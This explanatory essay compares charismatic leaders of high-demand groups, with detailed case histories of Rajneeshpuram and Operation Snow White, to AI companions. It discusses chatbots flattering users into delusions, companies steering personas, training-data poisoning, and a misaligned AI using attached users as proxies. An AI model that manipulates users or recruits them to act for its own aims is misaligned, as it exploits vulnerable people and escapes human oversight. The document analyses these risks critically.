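# Charismatic leaders, high-demand groups and the influence of AI companions

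## What is a high-demand group, and why compare its leader with an AI?

A high-demand group expects much of its members' time, money, obedience and loyalty, and makes it hard to leave. Members who leave may lose a marriage, a job, a home or a sense of purpose, and these losses are called exit costs. Many such groups are religious, but political and therapeutic groups can also be high-demand. Asking a lot of members is not wrong in itself, and monasteries do it openly. But some leaders have used their followers' devotion for worldly ends. Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh built a town in Oregon in the 1980s and fought for control of local government. In the 1970s, members of the Church of Scientology infiltrated US government offices in a campaign called Operation Snow White.

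Many people now talk with chatbots every day, and some come to love, trust or revere the character they talk to. The comparison with a charismatic leader starts with this attachment and the fact that users have hands, property and votes, which the character lacks.

### The word "cult" and its substitutes

Most people would call a high-demand group a cult. Scholars of religion have tended to avoid the word since the 1970s, partly because it assumes what a researcher may be trying to find out. In *The Not-So-New Religious Movements*, the sociologist Eileen Barker (2014) notes that "cult" in everyday speech already implies fraud, abuse, brainwashing and perhaps mass suicide. She prefers "new religious movement", meaning a religion whose members are mostly first-generation converts. This definition assumes nothing about how the group behaves, though Barker lists traits that such movements often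 have, including zealous converts, a sharp line between "them and us", and a founder who has extensive authority over followers' lives and is not bound by rules or tradition. The movements that became known through killings and suicides are a small part of the whole. Inform, a British charity that collects information on minority religions, had more than 4,500 organisations on file.

The word "cult" can also stigmatize a group. ReligionLink's *Don't call it a cult* quotes the scholar Megan Goodwin, who warns that the label can mark communities as "legitimate targets of state surveillance and violence". Rebecca Moore, a historian of religion, makes a similar case in *Cult, New Religious Movement, or Minority Religion?* (2018), an article for the website Erraticus. She accepts that harmful groups exist but prefers to speak of "cult-like behavior", which she also finds in college fraternities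 and sales teams.

The term "high-demand group" also has critics. Laycock (2024), in *A Cult by Any Other Name*, traces it to a 1972 book by Dean M. Kelley, who used "high demand movements" as an ideal type, a simplified model for explaining why conservative churches grew. By 1979 opponents of cults had adopted it as a more persuasive synonym for "cult", and Laycock argues that it now makes the old prejudice sound like expertise. This is a good objection when the term is used to condemn a group. It is weaker if the term refers only to what a group demands and what members lose by leaving, both of which an observer can check, and if any accusation of crime rests on separate evidence.

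### The brainwashing dispute

Brainwashing is the popular explanation for why followers do things for a leader that they would once have refused to do. The journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word into English as a translation of a Chinese colloquialism. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1961) studied the practice behind the word in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*. His subjects were forty Chinese and Western people who had gone through the Chinese Communist programme of "thought reform", some of them in prison. The programme combined confession, in which people exposed and renounced their past "evil", with re-education in the Communist image.

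Lifton drew from these cases eight features of a totalist environment. He considered the basis of the others to be milieu control, which is power over what people see, hear, read, write and eventually tell themselves. The other features include compulsory confession, jargon that cuts thought short, and doctrine that overrides a person's own experience. In a 1989 preface, he applied the scheme to cults, which he defined as groups with a charismatic leader who becomes an object of worship, patterns of thought reform, and exploitation of recruits by those above them.

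Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist, became the best-known advocate of the view that new religions in the United States used coercive persuasion, meaning coordinated programmes of influence that control behaviour. She led a task force on the subject for the American Psychological Association, the country's main professional body for psychologists. In a memorandum, a board of the association declined the task force's report because it "lacks the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach" that the association required (American Psychological Association, 1987). The board added that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue itself. An outside reviewer, Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, wrote that "brainwashing" explained nothing, and also that he had no sympathy for Rajneesh or Scientology.

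The best-known evidence against the theory comes from Barker's study of the Unification Church, whose members outsiders called Moonies. Barker (2011) recalls that she waited about two years to begin on her own terms, with independent funding and a full list of British members from which to draw a random sample. Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the movement's centres for days or weeks at a time. Her central test was the movement's residential weekend workshops, which cut guests off from the outside world so thoroughly that a member was likely to accompany them even to the bathroom. If that environment were irresistible, every guest should have joined. Barker reports in *In God's Name* that ninety per cent of more than a thousand participants did not, and that most who did later left of their own accord.

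These figures rule out irresistible, irreversible mind control, at least as practised by the Unification Church. The workshops were still productive for recruiters, since they brought in about one guest in ten. The figures are also better evidence about joining than about what happens to people who stay for years, which is what the more careful defenders of the brainwashing idea had in mind. *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology* (Kent and Lindquist, 2020) cites the sociologist Janja Lalich, who had spent years in a political group, the Democratic Workers Party. Lalich holds that groups do not typically use brainwashing to recruit people. She describes long-term members as living under "bounded choice", meaning that they still choose and remain responsible, but within a range of options that the group has narrowed and distorted.

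Kent takes a side in this debate, but he and Lindquist collect concessions from both camps. Benjamin Zablocki defended the concept of brainwashing but denied that it had anything to do with overthrowing free will. Lifton had already dismissed the idea of an all-powerful method as a myth. Barker never claimed that pressure has no effect. In *In God's Name* she describes a woman she calls Amy, who came to a spiritual movement through yoga classes and went to prison for her part in an attempted hijacking. The movement detached Amy from her family and kept her short of food and sleep, and a trainer humiliated and sexually abused her. Shortly before the hijacking, a higher-ranking member told her not to take part, but she felt she had gone too far to stop. Yet when the same trainer proposed throwing a troublesome member into a fire, Amy and the others refused. Barker concludes that a situation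 can become almost irresistible while some capacity to resist remains. Amy also believed that the movement's guru spoke to her in dreams, though he almost certainly did not know she existed.

Part of the remaining dispute concerns the scholars' own interests. Scholars on both sides have testified in court, and several had belonged to movements of the kind they wrote about. Richardson's *A critique of brainwashing claims* argues that the brainwashing explanation suits nearly everyone because it blames only the group. Moore explains the split more charitably, noting that therapists meet the people a group has hurt, while sociologists and historians look at whole memberships. The two sides also disagree about how far to trust defectors, members who leave and tell outsiders what the group has done. But both accept that ordinary people under sustained influence have sometimes done serious things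 for a cause or a leader, and a comparison with AI needs only that claim, not the strong theory.

### Companions, personas and proxies

An AI companion is a chatbot that a user treats as a friend, partner or confidant, even if it isn't sold as one. Its replies come from a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, and arrive within seconds at any hour. Its persona is the character it presents, including its name, manner and stated wishes. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats the persona as a deliberate design decision and notes that developers usually build companions to remember details such as birthdays and relatives' names. Users also shape the persona. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, describes how a model adapts its role to what the user has revealed in the conversation. It also describes sycophancy, the tendency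 to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of truth.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term "AI companion" for chatbots designed to engage people emotionally, but notes that some people unintentionally form relationships with general-purpose systems they had been using for work. An attached user is someone with a strong emotional bond to a persona, however the bond began. According to *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), some users reported "genuine grief" and serious mental health crises after a company removed a companion's affectionate behaviour or put it behind a paywall.

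Most use of AI companions is much lighter than that. In a survey of 404 regular users cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the most common reasons for continuing were fun and curiosity, with companionship ranked lower. Findings on the effects are mixed, with some studies reporting less loneliness and others no measurable change in emotional dependence. RAND's commentary *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) reports that 72 percent of teenagers have used an AI companion, but having used one does not imply attachment.

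A human proxy is a person who does in the world what an AI system wants done and cannot do itself. A request in the conversation counts as wanting, whether or not the system has an inner wish. Some tasks need a proxy because the law reserves them for persons. Software can't be registered as the owner of land, because the owner must be a human being or an organisation the law recognises, such as a company. An attached user could buy the land in their own name, or set up a company and run it as the persona suggested. Similarly, only a registered voter can cast a ballot. Other tasks need a physical body, such as walking into a building, taking a job there and opening a filing cabinet. Lobbying is a mixed case, since a program can draft a thousand letters but a politician has more reason to listen to a constituent who turns up in person.

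People are not needed for every task. Software can send messages and make payments through an account someone has opened for it, and records once kept in a cabinet may now be stored on a network.

### Three claims that people run together

Talk of chatbots "recruiting" or "manipulating" people mixes up three different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

**A persona can influence its users with no aim behind it.** This claim has the most direct support. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people's experiences with AI companions, describes one participant who quit their religion and another whose marriage improved, and observes that neither change required a superintelligent machine. These accounts show that influence happens, but not how often. The influence can also be harmful. RAND researchers analysed 43 cases of "AI psychosis", in which exchanges with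 a chatbot reinforced delusions. Some of these users believed they were in contact with the universe or a higher power. Sycophancy is enough to explain much of this, because a system that agrees with its users will also agree with one who believes they have a mission.

**A company or another person uses the persona to serve their own aims.** *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) points to general-purpose models whose output already serves somebody's interests: the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 misrepresents the status of Taiwan, and Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was given an instruction that restricted what it could mention about Musk and President Trump. The paper predicts that companions will be even more persuasive than such models, because they know their users intimately and the users are attached to them. That is a reasonable inference, though neither example involves a companion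 or an attached user. RAND raises the possibility that an outside attacker could poison a model's training data to exploit believers.

**A misaligned AI pursues its own aims through users.** A misaligned system acts on goals its developers did not intend. This is the most serious of the claims and the hardest to establish. A chat log in which a persona begs its user to protect it is weak evidence, because a model playing a role will write whatever suits the role. Stronger evidence would be a model that worked towards the same end with many unconnected users, without instruction, and continued when the role-play changed. *Large Language Lovers* suggests that the line between role-play and pursuing a goal might blur, because training models to satisfy users may by itself gradually make them act more like agents. The paper presents this as a suspicion rather than a finding.

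The claims also call for different remedies. Changes in training might reduce flattery, but they would not restrain a company that profits from its users' devotion. A historical leader had plans of his own, so he resembles the human operator or the misaligned system more than he resembles a chatbot that merely agrees.

### What the analogy has to show

In an argument by analogy, we infer that because two things are alike in known respects, a further feature of one is also found in the other. Adding more similarities does not make the inference good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. But we can't infer anything about congruent line segments from the fact that swans of the same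 colour flock together.

The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore set stricter conditions in 1966. The known similarities must be causally connected, in the familiar case, to the feature being inferred. There must also be no compelling reason to deny the same kind of connection in the new case, and no essential cause may be known to be missing there. Scientists once reasoned fruitfully about heat as if it were a fluid, but on Hesse's account the analogy became unacceptable once they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. A summary by Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, also puts causal relations at the centre of Hesse's account.

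The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the causal condition too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory. He inferred that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too, although there was no known causal link between this property and the other twelve. He was right, but his conclusion at the time was "Let the experiment be made." Resemblance without a known mechanism can be a good reason to investigate but is a poor basis for a forecast.

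Gurus' followers and some chatbot users both speak of awakening and of a higher power. This shared vocabulary does not establish whether a chatbot user would sign over a house. A comparison should examine what each of a leader's methods did, what it required, and whether software can supply that.

Lifton's milieu control removed the voices that might have contradicted the doctrine. It required power over a person's surroundings, as in a prison, a remote training centre or at least a supervised residential weekend. A chatbot has no such power and cannot stop a user's relatives from calling. However, it can be available at every hour, and users who give up other company for it have partly isolated themselves without being forced to. Kent and Lindquist quote the social psychologist Alexandra Stein's view that brainwashing can occur in "one-on-one cults". If she is right, a group is not always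 necessary. But a controlling human partner can also restrict someone's movements, for example by taking away the car keys, which a chatbot cannot do.

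## What did Rajneesh's followers do for him in Oregon?

In 1981, Rajneesh's followers began building a town, Rajneeshpuram, on ranch land in central Oregon. They had left by 1986. *United States v. Croft* (Canby, 1997), a federal appeal ruling on two of the town's leaders, puts the population at about 4,000, with as many as 15,000 followers at the annual celebrations. The historian Carl Abbott, in *Rajneeshees*, gives roughly 7,000 residents and notes that some lived there only part of the time.

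Rajneesh was a former philosophy teacher who had gathered a large Western following at a commune in Poona, India. His disciples called themselves sannyasins, dressed in red or orange and wore necklaces with his picture. Most of what they did for him was legal. They gave money, worked long hours, moved house, voted and sued. A small group around his secretary also poisoned hundreds of people and plotted to kill a federal prosecutor.

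### The silent guru and his secretary

Rajneesh did not speak in public from 1981 until the end of October 1984. In private he still talked, mainly to his secretary, Ma Anand Sheela. The Oregon Historical Society (2002) calls her the only person who regularly spoke with him, and Canby describes her job as passing on his orders and carrying them out.

Ava Avalos, a member who later testified for the government, described the rest of the chain of command in court. According to the transcript, Epstein Exposed's *Criminal trial testimony* (2011), Sheela saw Rajneesh every evening to discuss ranch business and ask what he wanted done. She met the department heads each week at her house, and they passed her instructions on to their workers. Sally-Anne Croft ran the finances, and Susan Hagan ran construction and the security force. When Sheela was away, Croft or another deputy, Vidya, saw Rajneesh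 instead. Sheela insisted that the three women tell each other whatever he said, so that he could not use one against another. Almost everyone else had to trust that an order came from him.

Followers also could not easily verify that Rajneesh had written his letters. Avalos's first job at the ranch was to answer disciples who had written to him for spiritual advice. Typists read each letter, wrote a few lines and added a quotation from his books, and Sheela signed for him. In an account published by The New Republic, one follower remembers sending Rajneesh a love letter and getting one back, which a typist may well have written. The follower recalls feeling "totally fulfilled" by his love while waiting to go to Oregon.

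### Land, votes and a city

Sheela bought the Big Muddy Ranch on 10 July 1981. It covered 64,000 acres, about a hundred square miles, and cost $5.75 million, according to a 1994 chronology in The Oregonian, a Portland newspaper. A company, the Rajneesh Investment Corporation, was the owner of record. Followers' money then paid for construction. All this was lawful and required only a buyer with money and a company to hold the title.

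Rajneesh entered the country on a medical visa, supposedly for back treatment, and later pleaded guilty to having entered fraudulently. The Oregonian reports that more than 400 foreign followers, under his and Sheela's direction, applied for citizenship based on sham marriages to Americans. Avalos watched couples who had no relationship rehearse for immigration interviews by learning each other's personal habits. She loved the Englishman she married, but said they would never have married if they had not been in the United States.

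In April 1982 Sheela told about sixty followers to move to Antelope, a town eighteen miles from the ranch, so that the group could win control of its council that November. Antelope had so few voters that sixty people willing to move on request could outvote them. The existing residents tried to dissolve the town first, but the newcomers could already vote and voted the proposal down. After the November election the group controlled Antelope, which it renamed Rajneesh.

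On 18 May 1982 the group also incorporated 2,013 acres of the ranch as the city of Rajneeshpuram. Oregon's land-use laws restricted building on farmland, and a city would face fewer restrictions. It could also have a police force, which the group soon armed. In October 1983 the state's attorney general, David Frohnmayer, filed a civil suit to dissolve the city for breaching the separation of church and state. According to Archives West's *Rajneesh Legal Services Corporation records*, the city's attorney had maintained that the city was independent of its only landowner and of the movement. A federal judge struck down the incorporation in December 1985. Two years later, after the residents had left, the Oregon Supreme Court ruled that it had been legal.

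### Guards and microphones

In July 1983 a bomb exploded in the group's hotel in Portland, which Avalos was managing. Sheela doubled the security force and drew up a list of 24 people she considered the strongest on the ranch and ready to defend Rajneesh with their lives. The commune's police chief told Avalos that she was on it. The 24 trained with pistols, rifles and Uzis. Avalos testified that the ranch had bought and registered its guns legally. The 24 also took two-hour shifts in a guard tower behind Rajneesh's house, on top of their ordinary work. By the summer of 1985 Avalos was sleeping about four hours a night.

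The illegal bugging began in January 1984, when Sheela feared both the police and dissident followers. The Oregonian reports that she spent $100,000 a month on telephone taps and on microphones hidden in cabins, workplaces and hotel rooms. Her listeners monitored at least 36 telephones around the clock, including pay phones that visitors used. Sheela later claimed that Rajneesh had ordered the operation because he saw enemies everywhere. Hinduism Today's *Sheela Defects to Europe, Rajneeshism Is Dead* (1985) reports that Rajneesh accused her of bugging his own room.

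### The Share-a-Home programme

By 1984 officials in Wasco County, where the ranch was, were delaying or refusing building permits that the commune needed. Three people governed the county, and Sheela set out to win two of their seats in the November election. Her followers did not have enough votes, so she decided to bring in more voters.

The group announced the Share-a-Home programme on 6 September as charity for homeless people. The New Republic's *Bhagwan's Biggest Gamble* describes an offer of a free bus ride to the ranch, free room and board with no duty to work, and a free ticket home for anyone who did not settle. Followers chartered buses in cities across the country on Sheela's American Express card, and promised recruits food, beer and rest, according to the Cult Education Institute's *Rajneeshee leaders take revenge on The Dalles with poison, homeless*. By mid-October, perhaps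 3,500 people were living at the ranch under the programme. At dinner, the group reminded adult citizens over a loudspeaker that they could register to vote. Some guests said that the group withheld food, clothing or bedding from those who refused to register, and one alleged a beating. According to The Oregonian, followers also put Haldol, a powerful tranquilliser, in some guests' mashed potatoes.

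The group tried to use an Oregon rule that let people register to vote after twenty days' residence. Bringing in new residents was not in itself a crime, but election officials could question whether an application was genuine. On 10 October the county clerk, Sue Proffitt, stopped all new registrations because fraud was probable, and Oregon's secretary of state, Norma Paulus, required applicants to attend special hearings. The group had delivered more than 3,000 registration cards. At the first hearing, officials accepted fourteen of the roughly two hundred people who came. The group's declared candidate withdrew three days later, and on election day only 249 residents of Rajneeshpuram voted, almost none of them in the county contest.

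Many of the guests had already left. After Sheela scolded them at a meeting on 21 September, 225 crowded into the nearest bus depot. The next day the group stopped promising return tickets to new arrivals. The Salvation Army said it spent more than $100,000 on housing, feeding and sending home people the group had left in nearby towns.

### The poisonings

The other half of the election plan was to keep opponents at home, and it began with officials. On 29 August 1984 the three county commissioners inspected the ranch, then found their car had a flat tire. While they waited for the repair, a representative of the Rajneesh Medical Corporation brought them water. Two of the commissioners, both public critics of the group, became seriously ill with salmonella, a bacterial infection of the gut. The third, who was considered sympathetic, drank water from the same pitcher but in his own glass,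 and stayed well.

In September and October the disease spread through The Dalles, the county's largest city. *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis* (JAMA, 1997) counted 751 cases in two waves, most of them linked to ten restaurants, and concluded that someone had deliberately contaminated salad bars. No one died, but about 45 people went to hospital. The investigators found no shared water supply, food or supplier that could explain the outbreak, but a strain from the commune's laboratory was indistinguishable from the one that had made people ill.

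Sheela gave the order. Ma Anand Puja, a nurse who ran the commune's medical centre, supplied the bacteria in unlabelled vials to small secret teams. The teams knew or suspected what they were carrying, according to an article quoted by the blog Afflictor. David Knapp, the mayor of Rajneeshpuram, known in the movement as Krishna Deva, was among those who spread the liquid. Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election* calls the attack a "trial run" for election day, and one perpetrator later confessed that it was meant to test the idea of contaminating the city's water. The group dropped the larger plan when it saw that it could not win the election. Because the food was self-service, the teams could contaminate it without breaking in or deceiving an official. A state health official at first blamed poor hygiene by restaurant workers.

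### Arson and the murder plots

The attempt to win the election failed, and the permits remained blocked. On 14 January 1985 a squad acting on Sheela's orders broke into the county courthouse and set fire to the planning office. In May a jury awarded $1.7 million to Helen Byron, a former member who had sued to recover money she had lent. Sheela told a few followers that the commune would never get a fair trial in Oregon and must take the law into its own hands.

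A series of meetings followed, some in Sheela's bedroom. Avalos recalled Sheela telling people to set aside any morality. Sheela named enemies to be killed, including Charles Turner, the United States Attorney for Oregon, whose office was investigating the sham marriages. Members understood that if he proved fraud, the government could deport Rajneesh, and that the ranch would not survive without Rajneesh. Canby recounts that Hagan then took over one meeting to make clear that Sheela was forcing no one and that "everyone is taking responsibility on their own."

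The plotters chose a "hit team". Jane Stork, known in the movement as Shanti Bhadra, and Phyllis Caldwell bought handguns in Texas and New Mexico, because the commune could not use guns registered in its name. Avalos helped find Turner's house. She and a companion swapped their red clothes for ordinary ones and gained access to the local voter files by pretending to survey opinion on President Reagan's economic plan. They spent hours parked near his home. Nobody attacked Turner, and one of the plotters threw the guns into a lake with others' approval.

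Avalos later said she had taken part because she was desperate to belong to a group and have a family. By her account, several people objected at one of the meetings, and one woman said that she could not kill anybody but supported Sheela.

Another plot came closer to killing its target, Rajneesh's doctor, Swami Devaraj, who belonged to the commune. Sheela feared that he would use his access to Rajneesh to have his wife replace her. On 6 July 1985, Stork stabbed Devaraj with a poisoned syringe during a celebration, and he nearly died.

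### The collapse and the sentences

Sheela left for Europe in mid-September 1985, and several other leaders followed her. On 16 September Rajneesh accused her of the salmonella outbreak and of plots against his doctor, dentist and companion, and invited investigators in. They found the microphones and a laboratory, and soon began investigating him too. Federal agents arrested him in North Carolina in October, when his jet stopped to refuel on the way to Bermuda, and West German police arrested Sheela. Canby, The Oregonian, the Oregon Historical Society and The New Republic together report the outcomes.

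| Person | Position | Main convictions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneesh | Guru | Two immigration felonies | Ten years suspended, $400,000 fine, ordered out of the country |
| Sheela | Secretary | Attempted murder, assault, arson, wiretapping, immigration fraud | Ten years, of which she served 29 months |
| Stork | Senior member | Attempted murder of Devaraj | Ten years, of which she served 20 months |
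| Croft and Hagan | Finance; construction and security | Conspiracy to murder Turner | Five years each |
| Langford | Weapons expert | Conspiracy to murder | Served three years |
| Peralta | Sheela's aide | Conspiracy to murder | Served two years |
| Caldwell | Member | Wiretapping | Five years' probation |
| Avalos | Assistant to Croft | None | Immunity for testifying |

Prosecutors charged Sheela again in 1990 over the Turner plot but could not extradite her from Switzerland.

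A tiny fraction of the commune planned or took part in violence. The wiretapping involved more people, and 25 were under indictment or had pleaded guilty by the end of 1985. The marriages may have involved hundreds. *Grand jury testimony* (Epstein Exposed, 2011), a list of 72 witnesses before the Wasco County grand jury, is a rough guide to the rest of the residents. Eleven witnesses, including an insurance agent and the editor of the commune's newspaper, described life and work at the ranch and gave no evidence of crime. But about twenty others asked for a lawyer or invoked their right to silence, so the list cannot show how many people knew about the crimes.

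### What did Rajneesh know?

Rajneesh said that he had been out of touch with his disciples and unaware of what Sheela was doing to them, but in his guilty plea he admitted conspiring to arrange the marriages. He also took part in the commune's legal strategy. When its entire legal staff warned him that they would lose the case over the city, he told them to fight on, according to the Cult Education Institute's *Rajneeshee leaders see enemies everywhere as questions compound*. Sheela told a German magazine that he had rehearsed her gestures and glances for the press.

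The most damaging testimony about the killings concerns a tape. Avalos said that after people objected to murder at a meeting, Sheela asked Rajneesh about it and returned with a recording of his answer. As Avalos summarised it, he said that killing people would be necessary if they were to stay in Oregon and was not such a bad thing. He also praised Hitler's vision, so members called it "the Hitler tape". If her account is right, he approved of murder in principle. In her summary, however, he named no target. She was also testifying under immunity, about a recording she found hard to hear and knew partly from another member's version. She mistakenly listed Sheela's former husband, John Shelfer, among the objectors at the earlier meeting, when his passport showed that he was abroad. Canby accepted the government's explanation that she and two other witnesses had confused the dates of different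 meetings.

The attack on Devaraj, however, suggests that Sheela acted on her own. Rajneesh had no evident reason to want his own doctor dead, while Sheela had a rival to remove, and she was evidently capable of ordering a serious crime for her own purposes. Rajneesh's followers still blame her, as Osho News' *Same old leopard, same old spots* does. But she and Rajneesh both had strong reasons to accuse each other, so neither's claims are reliable without other evidence. Years later, when asked whether Rajneesh had sanctioned the poisonings, Frohnmayer replied that "His philosophy is not incompatible with poisoning", as quoted in the University of Oregon's *Apocalypse Here*. That is an opinion about Rajneesh's outlook and does not show that he gave an order.

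The evidence therefore establishes that Rajneesh took part in the immigration fraud and gives some reason to think that he approved of killing in general terms, but it does not establish that he ordered a particular attack. At a bail hearing after his arrest, a federal prosecutor conceded that he could not link Rajneesh to the murder plots, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Assassination Plots on Guru's Behalf Alleged*. The prosecutor also argued that followers would act to protect Rajneesh from any perceived threat, however slight, which would mean that he did not need to give the order.

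Prosecutors charged Rajneesh only with the immigration offences and his attempted flight. This is weak evidence of innocence, because much of the testimony came too late. Avalos first appeared before the county grand jury on 15 November 1985, the day after Rajneesh pleaded guilty and left for India. The federal indictment over the Turner plot followed in May 1990, four months after his death.

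## How did Scientologists infiltrate government offices?

In the 1970s the Guardian's Office, a department of the Church of Scientology, placed followers in clerical jobs at US government agencies, where they copied files about Scientology and its founder, the American writer L. Ron Hubbard. Staff typed, numbered and filed their orders, the replies and the stolen papers, and in 1977 the FBI found many of these documents in the office's filing cabinets. By contrast, Sheela gave most of her orders by word of mouth, and investigators later had to rely on what witnesses remembered.

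Operation Snow White is unusually well documented. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulation of Evidence*, a statement of facts that prosecutors and nine defendants agreed on in 1979. Much of it comes from Michael Meisner, a Guardian's Office official who surrendered and became the government's main witness, but seized papers and a handwriting expert support him on most points. By agreeing to the statement, the defendants gave up the right to dispute the facts, and in return the court would convict each of them on only one count.

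### The Guardian's Office

The church created the office in March 1966. In 1992 it told the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, that the office was meant to handle lawsuits and other outside business so that church executives could concentrate on religious work. The church's lawyer later submitted these answers to a Florida court (Yingling, 2002, *Affidavit of Monique E. Yingling*). Hubbard's wife, Mary Sue Hubbard, was the first Guardian. In January 1969 she passed the title to Jane Kember and became Controller, a higher post that supervised the office. Kember ran the office from Saint Hill Manor in East Grinstead, England. It had its American headquarters in Los Angeles and local offices in Washington and about thirty other cities.

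Each office had bureaus for public relations, legal affairs, finance, social programmes and information. The Information Bureau, called the Intelligence Bureau until July 1973, did the spying. Its worldwide head, Morris Budlong, told staff to replace "intelligence" with "information" and "investigation" with "inquiry" in anything that would circulate widely. Budlong wrote that the purpose was to give the section "a cover of its own". Mary Sue Hubbard approved the order.

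The Guardian's Office trained recruits in both office procedure and spying. Meisner had left university in 1971 to supervise Scientology courses full time. He joined the Guardian's Office in 1973 and spent several months training in Los Angeles, where he learned to draft and route reports, supervise covert agents and file stolen documents under the correct label. His first job back in Washington included collecting personal information to keep unhappy members from causing trouble. In January 1974 Kember put him in charge of all the office's intelligence work in the capital.

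The most important documents were Guardian Orders. Each stated a purpose, described the "ideal scene" it should bring about, and listed numbered targets with the official responsible for each. Senior staff could draft an order, but only Hubbard, Mary Sue Hubbard and Kember could issue one. Anyone who wanted to try something new sent a written proposal up the hierarchy, with lines at the bottom for approval and refusal. Officials followed these rules even for trivial matters. In May 1976 Richard Weigand, who headed the Information Bureau in the United States, wanted to cancel a target that was no longer needed. His superior, Henning Heldt, replied that only Kember could cancel it, since she had approved the order.

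### From records requests to burglary

In 1973 the church's senior management lived aboard a ship, the *Apollo*, and several Mediterranean countries had refused to let it into their ports. Hubbard blamed false reports from British and American officials, and on 20 April he wrote the Snow White programme in response. As Yingling quotes it, the programme proposed lawsuits in every affected country to bring the reports to light and then, if necessary, complaints to the United Nations and the European Commission on Human Rights. It aimed to have all false and secret files "brought to view and legally expunged". An Ontario judge who reviewed the text in 1985 gave weight to the word "legally" and criticised a police officer for describing the programme as illegal, though he did not find that the officer had committed fraud.

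The church made lawful requests for records and sued agencies that refused them. But on 21 November 1973, less than seven months into the programme, Kember wrote to Heldt that the Guardian's Office also had "some documents, illegally obtained", about messages between branches of Interpol, the international police organisation. She believed that Interpol's Washington bureau had a file on Hubbard and told Heldt to get it, adding "I leave you to work out how." In April 1975 Heldt passed the task to Weigand, explaining that the lawyers were already seeking the same papers under the Freedom of Information Act but that the legal route was "at best lengthy".

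The largest effort was against the IRS, which was in dispute with the church over whether the church's branches should be exempt from tax. On 21 October 1974 Kember issued Guardian Order 1361, which called for immediately placing an agent in the IRS in Washington and obtaining the agency's files on Hubbard and Scientology. The order also targeted the tax offices in Los Angeles and London and the tax division of the Justice Department. Less than two weeks later, a team secretly recorded a meeting of senior IRS officials about Scientology. Duke Snider, the Scientology official who sent the transcript to England, evidently knew that the recording was a crime. He mentioned new federal laws and warned that the repercussions would be great if the transcript ever reached "the hands of the enemy".

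The lawful and unlawful methods came to support each other. In 1975 the church was suing the IRS for records, and a government lawyer had to prepare an index of every document the agency was withholding. The church's lawyers were entitled to a copy and passed it to the Guardian's Office, whose agent in the IRS used it as a list of documents to copy. The following year another order extended this approach to other agencies that had refused the church's requests.

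The church told the IRS it did not believe the Guardian's Office had ever called its infiltrations "Snow White", though it said someone might have misused the term. The main burglary orders do have other names and numbers, but their aim was close to the one Hubbard had set, which was to find and get rid of what governments had on file about the church.

### A clerk at the IRS

In late summer 1974, before Kember issued her order, Cindy Raymond in Los Angeles told Meisner to find a loyal Scientologist who could get a job at the IRS. Raymond was the Information Bureau's collections officer, in charge of gathering documents. She and Meisner discussed the search at least weekly for about a month. Meisner and his subordinate Mitchell Hermann interviewed several members without success, so in September Raymond herself chose Gerald Wolfe, who moved to Washington in October.

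The IRS had a hiring freeze, and Snider sent a telex from Los Angeles to ask whether Wolfe would get past it. Wolfe did, and started work as a clerk-typist on 18 November. Snider replied with an abbreviation that meant "very very well done" and informed Budlong, who sent congratulations from England.

In early December, Meisner and Hermann took a Scientology file out of the IRS building, copied it and returned it the next day, to show Wolfe how easy it was. Hermann then told Wolfe which lawyer's office to concentrate on. Shortly before 30 December, Wolfe entered the office without permission, copied many documents on an IRS machine, and put the originals back. He handed the copies to Meisner at a restaurant in Virginia.

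Meisner read them, underlined the parts he thought his superiors would want, and typed a summary with a number beside each point to show which document it came from. His memorandum of 30 December had at least 98 pages of IRS papers attached. The head of the Washington office initialled it the same day and sent it to Heldt's office in Los Angeles. Weigand initialled it on 6 January and his colleague Gregory Willardson on 10 January, before it reached Raymond. A copy went to Mary Sue Hubbard. Prosecutors later used the initials to help show who had seen the memorandum.

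Apart from the job and the copying, which required someone inside the building, the work was ordinary office work, and there was soon too much of it. By the end of May 1975, Wolfe had taken enough paper to make a stack about ten feet high. Meisner and Hermann stopped writing summaries and forwarded everything. Willardson told his superiors that this had caused a crisis and asked for money to summarise, copy and cross-file 15,000 documents. He justified the rush by saying that Heldt and Mary Sue Hubbard needed to know the IRS's intentions as fast as possible while the church was negotiating over its tax exemption.

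The Public Relations Bureau wanted to publish some of the papers, but this would have exposed the theft. Willardson therefore designed Project Horn, a plan to make it look as if an invented IRS employee with a grudge had leaked files on several organisations. To support this story, Wolfe took papers on Bob Jones University and the Unification Church. Kember wrote on the proposal that it was "a really bright idea".

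Other agents besides Wolfe included Nancy Douglass, who took documents from the Drug Enforcement Administration, and Sharon Thomas, who worked first in Coast Guard intelligence. According to the D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling, *United States of America v. Henning Heldt and Duke Snider* (1981), Thomas later became secretary to the Justice Department lawyer defending against a Scientology lawsuit for Interpol records. She gave Meisner papers from the lawyer's files.

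### Discovery and cover-up

On two evenings in May 1976, Wolfe and Meisner went to the federal courthouse in Washington and copied the files of Nathan Dodell, a government lawyer who handled cases against the church. A night librarian became suspicious, and when they returned on 11 June, he called the FBI. Two agents questioned the men and let them go. Meisner phoned Hermann, who was by then based in Los Angeles, and flew there the next morning.

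Senior Church officials decided to send Wolfe back to Washington with a false story and to keep Meisner hidden. Wolfe would say that he had met a man called Foster in a bar, that Foster was teaching him legal research, and that they had made false IRS passes as a drunken joke. Church officers drilled him on the details. On 30 June, an FBI agent met Wolfe by chance in a corridor at the IRS, where Wolfe still worked, and arrested him.

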